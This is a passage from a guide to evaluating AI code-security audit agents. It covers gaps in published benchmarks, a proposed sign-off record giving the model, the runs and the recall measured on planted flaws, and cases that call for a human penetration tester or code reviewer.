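The four benchmarks that Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri discuss in most detail, which are the first four in the table, evaluate generation and not detection. They say the same of existing benchmarks in general, but the second row shows that this isn't true. Their stronger point is that an agent can do well on common flaws and still miss the type that is most frequent in a particular company's code. A detection benchmark is useful for choosing which agents to try, and the team can then use its own cases to choose between them.

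Published evaluations often leave out comparisons that a buyer would need. In August 2026, Nie, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security*, reviewed 100 peer-reviewed papers and counted how many used each of these practices:

| Practice | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Comparison with conventional, non-AI tools | 36% |
| Comparison with other agents | 28% |
| Check of whether results stay consistent | 18% |
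| Labels verified by experts or against a reference | 16% |
| Comparison with people | 12% |
| Comparison with a plain language model | 9% |

A test needs a plain model as a baseline to show whether an elaborate agent adds anything to the model inside it. Semgrep included one and found that Claude Security cost much more than the baseline but had no higher recall. Semgrep also names consistency as one of the four things it measures, but its published results table has no figure for it.

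The survey includes agents for penetration testing, network defence and other tasks, so its percentages don't describe code audits alone. It also leaves out preprints and anything published after March 2026. A team can avoid the same gaps at little cost by giving its cases to the same model with a one-sentence prompt, to a static analyser, and to an engineer with a fixed amount of time. If the full audit does no better than the one-sentence prompt, the team has no reason to pay for the full audit.

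### The sign-off record

Whoever approves a release needs to know what the audit covered and how well it performed in the test. The file that /cso saves is a good start, but its format has no field for the model, the number of runs, the measured recall or the version of the code as a whole. A fuller record for the invoice application might look like this:

| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Code | The whole repository at commit `4f2c91a` |
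| Scope | /cso without flags, all 15 phases. Nobody attacked the running application |
| Model | Claude Opus 5.5, used on 2 December 2026 |
| Prompt | /cso 2.0.0 without the exclusion for audit logs. The team has saved a copy |
| Filters in force | Confidence threshold of 8. The agent discards missing login limits, missing hardening and forged log entries |
| Runs | Three, with their findings combined |
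| Measured recall | 14 of 20 planted flaws (70%, with a 95% interval of 48% to 85%) |
| False alarms | 3 of 20 safe versions |
| Not covered | The gateway, the PDF store's settings, the payment provider's live service, and whether anyone reads the alerts |
| Open findings | One accepted risk, with a reason and a review date |
| Decision | The name of the person who approved the release |

The recall in this record applies only to this combination of model, prompt, filters and number of runs. The model's name alone may not identify the version tested. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri used providers' general model names instead of dated versions, and they warn that provider updates could change a model's behaviour. A team should rerun its test cases whenever it changes the model or prompt, and perhaps every few months even if it changes nothing. If the agent misses several flaws that it used to find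 in every run, the old recall figure no longer holds.

The "not covered" row should also list any OWASP categories the team had no test cases for. A recall of 70% on access control and injection flaws doesn't measure how well the audit finds cryptographic flaws.

### When to bring in an expert

The disclaimer at the end of every /cso report advises hiring a professional penetration testing firm for production systems that handle payments, personal information or other sensitive data, and using /cso between professional audits. The invoice application handles payments and bank details, so by that standard it needs a penetration test even if the agent finds nothing.

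Other situations also call for an expert:

- Many customers share one system, and complicated rules decide what each may see or do. SRLabs, a security consultancy, considers business logic the riskiest gap in AI-based reviews. It has an interest in selling expert reviews, but Airbnb's agents also missed this kind of flaw.
- The developers or their agent wrote their own login system, encryption or permission checks instead of using an established package.
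- The threat model still has "unknown" next to a threat that could do serious harm.
- The team hasn't measured recall for a category in which one missed flaw would be very costly, or the measured recall is low.
- The agent's runs disagree about a severe finding, and nobody on the team can settle it with a test.
- A customer or outside researcher reports a serious flaw that the audit missed.

The kind of review should depend on why the expert is called. A penetration tester can check whether the gateway limits logins and whether the PDF store is public. An expert who reads the code can better judge custom encryption or a rare sequence of events that a tester may not trigger in a few days.

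The expert should receive the threat model and the list of what the audit didn't cover, but should see the agent's findings only after finishing a first pass. This makes the expert's list more independent of the agent's when the team compares the two using capture-recapture. The team can turn each confirmed flaw that the agent missed into a new test case. If the expert finds several serious flaws in a category where the agent scored well, the planted cases were probably too easy.
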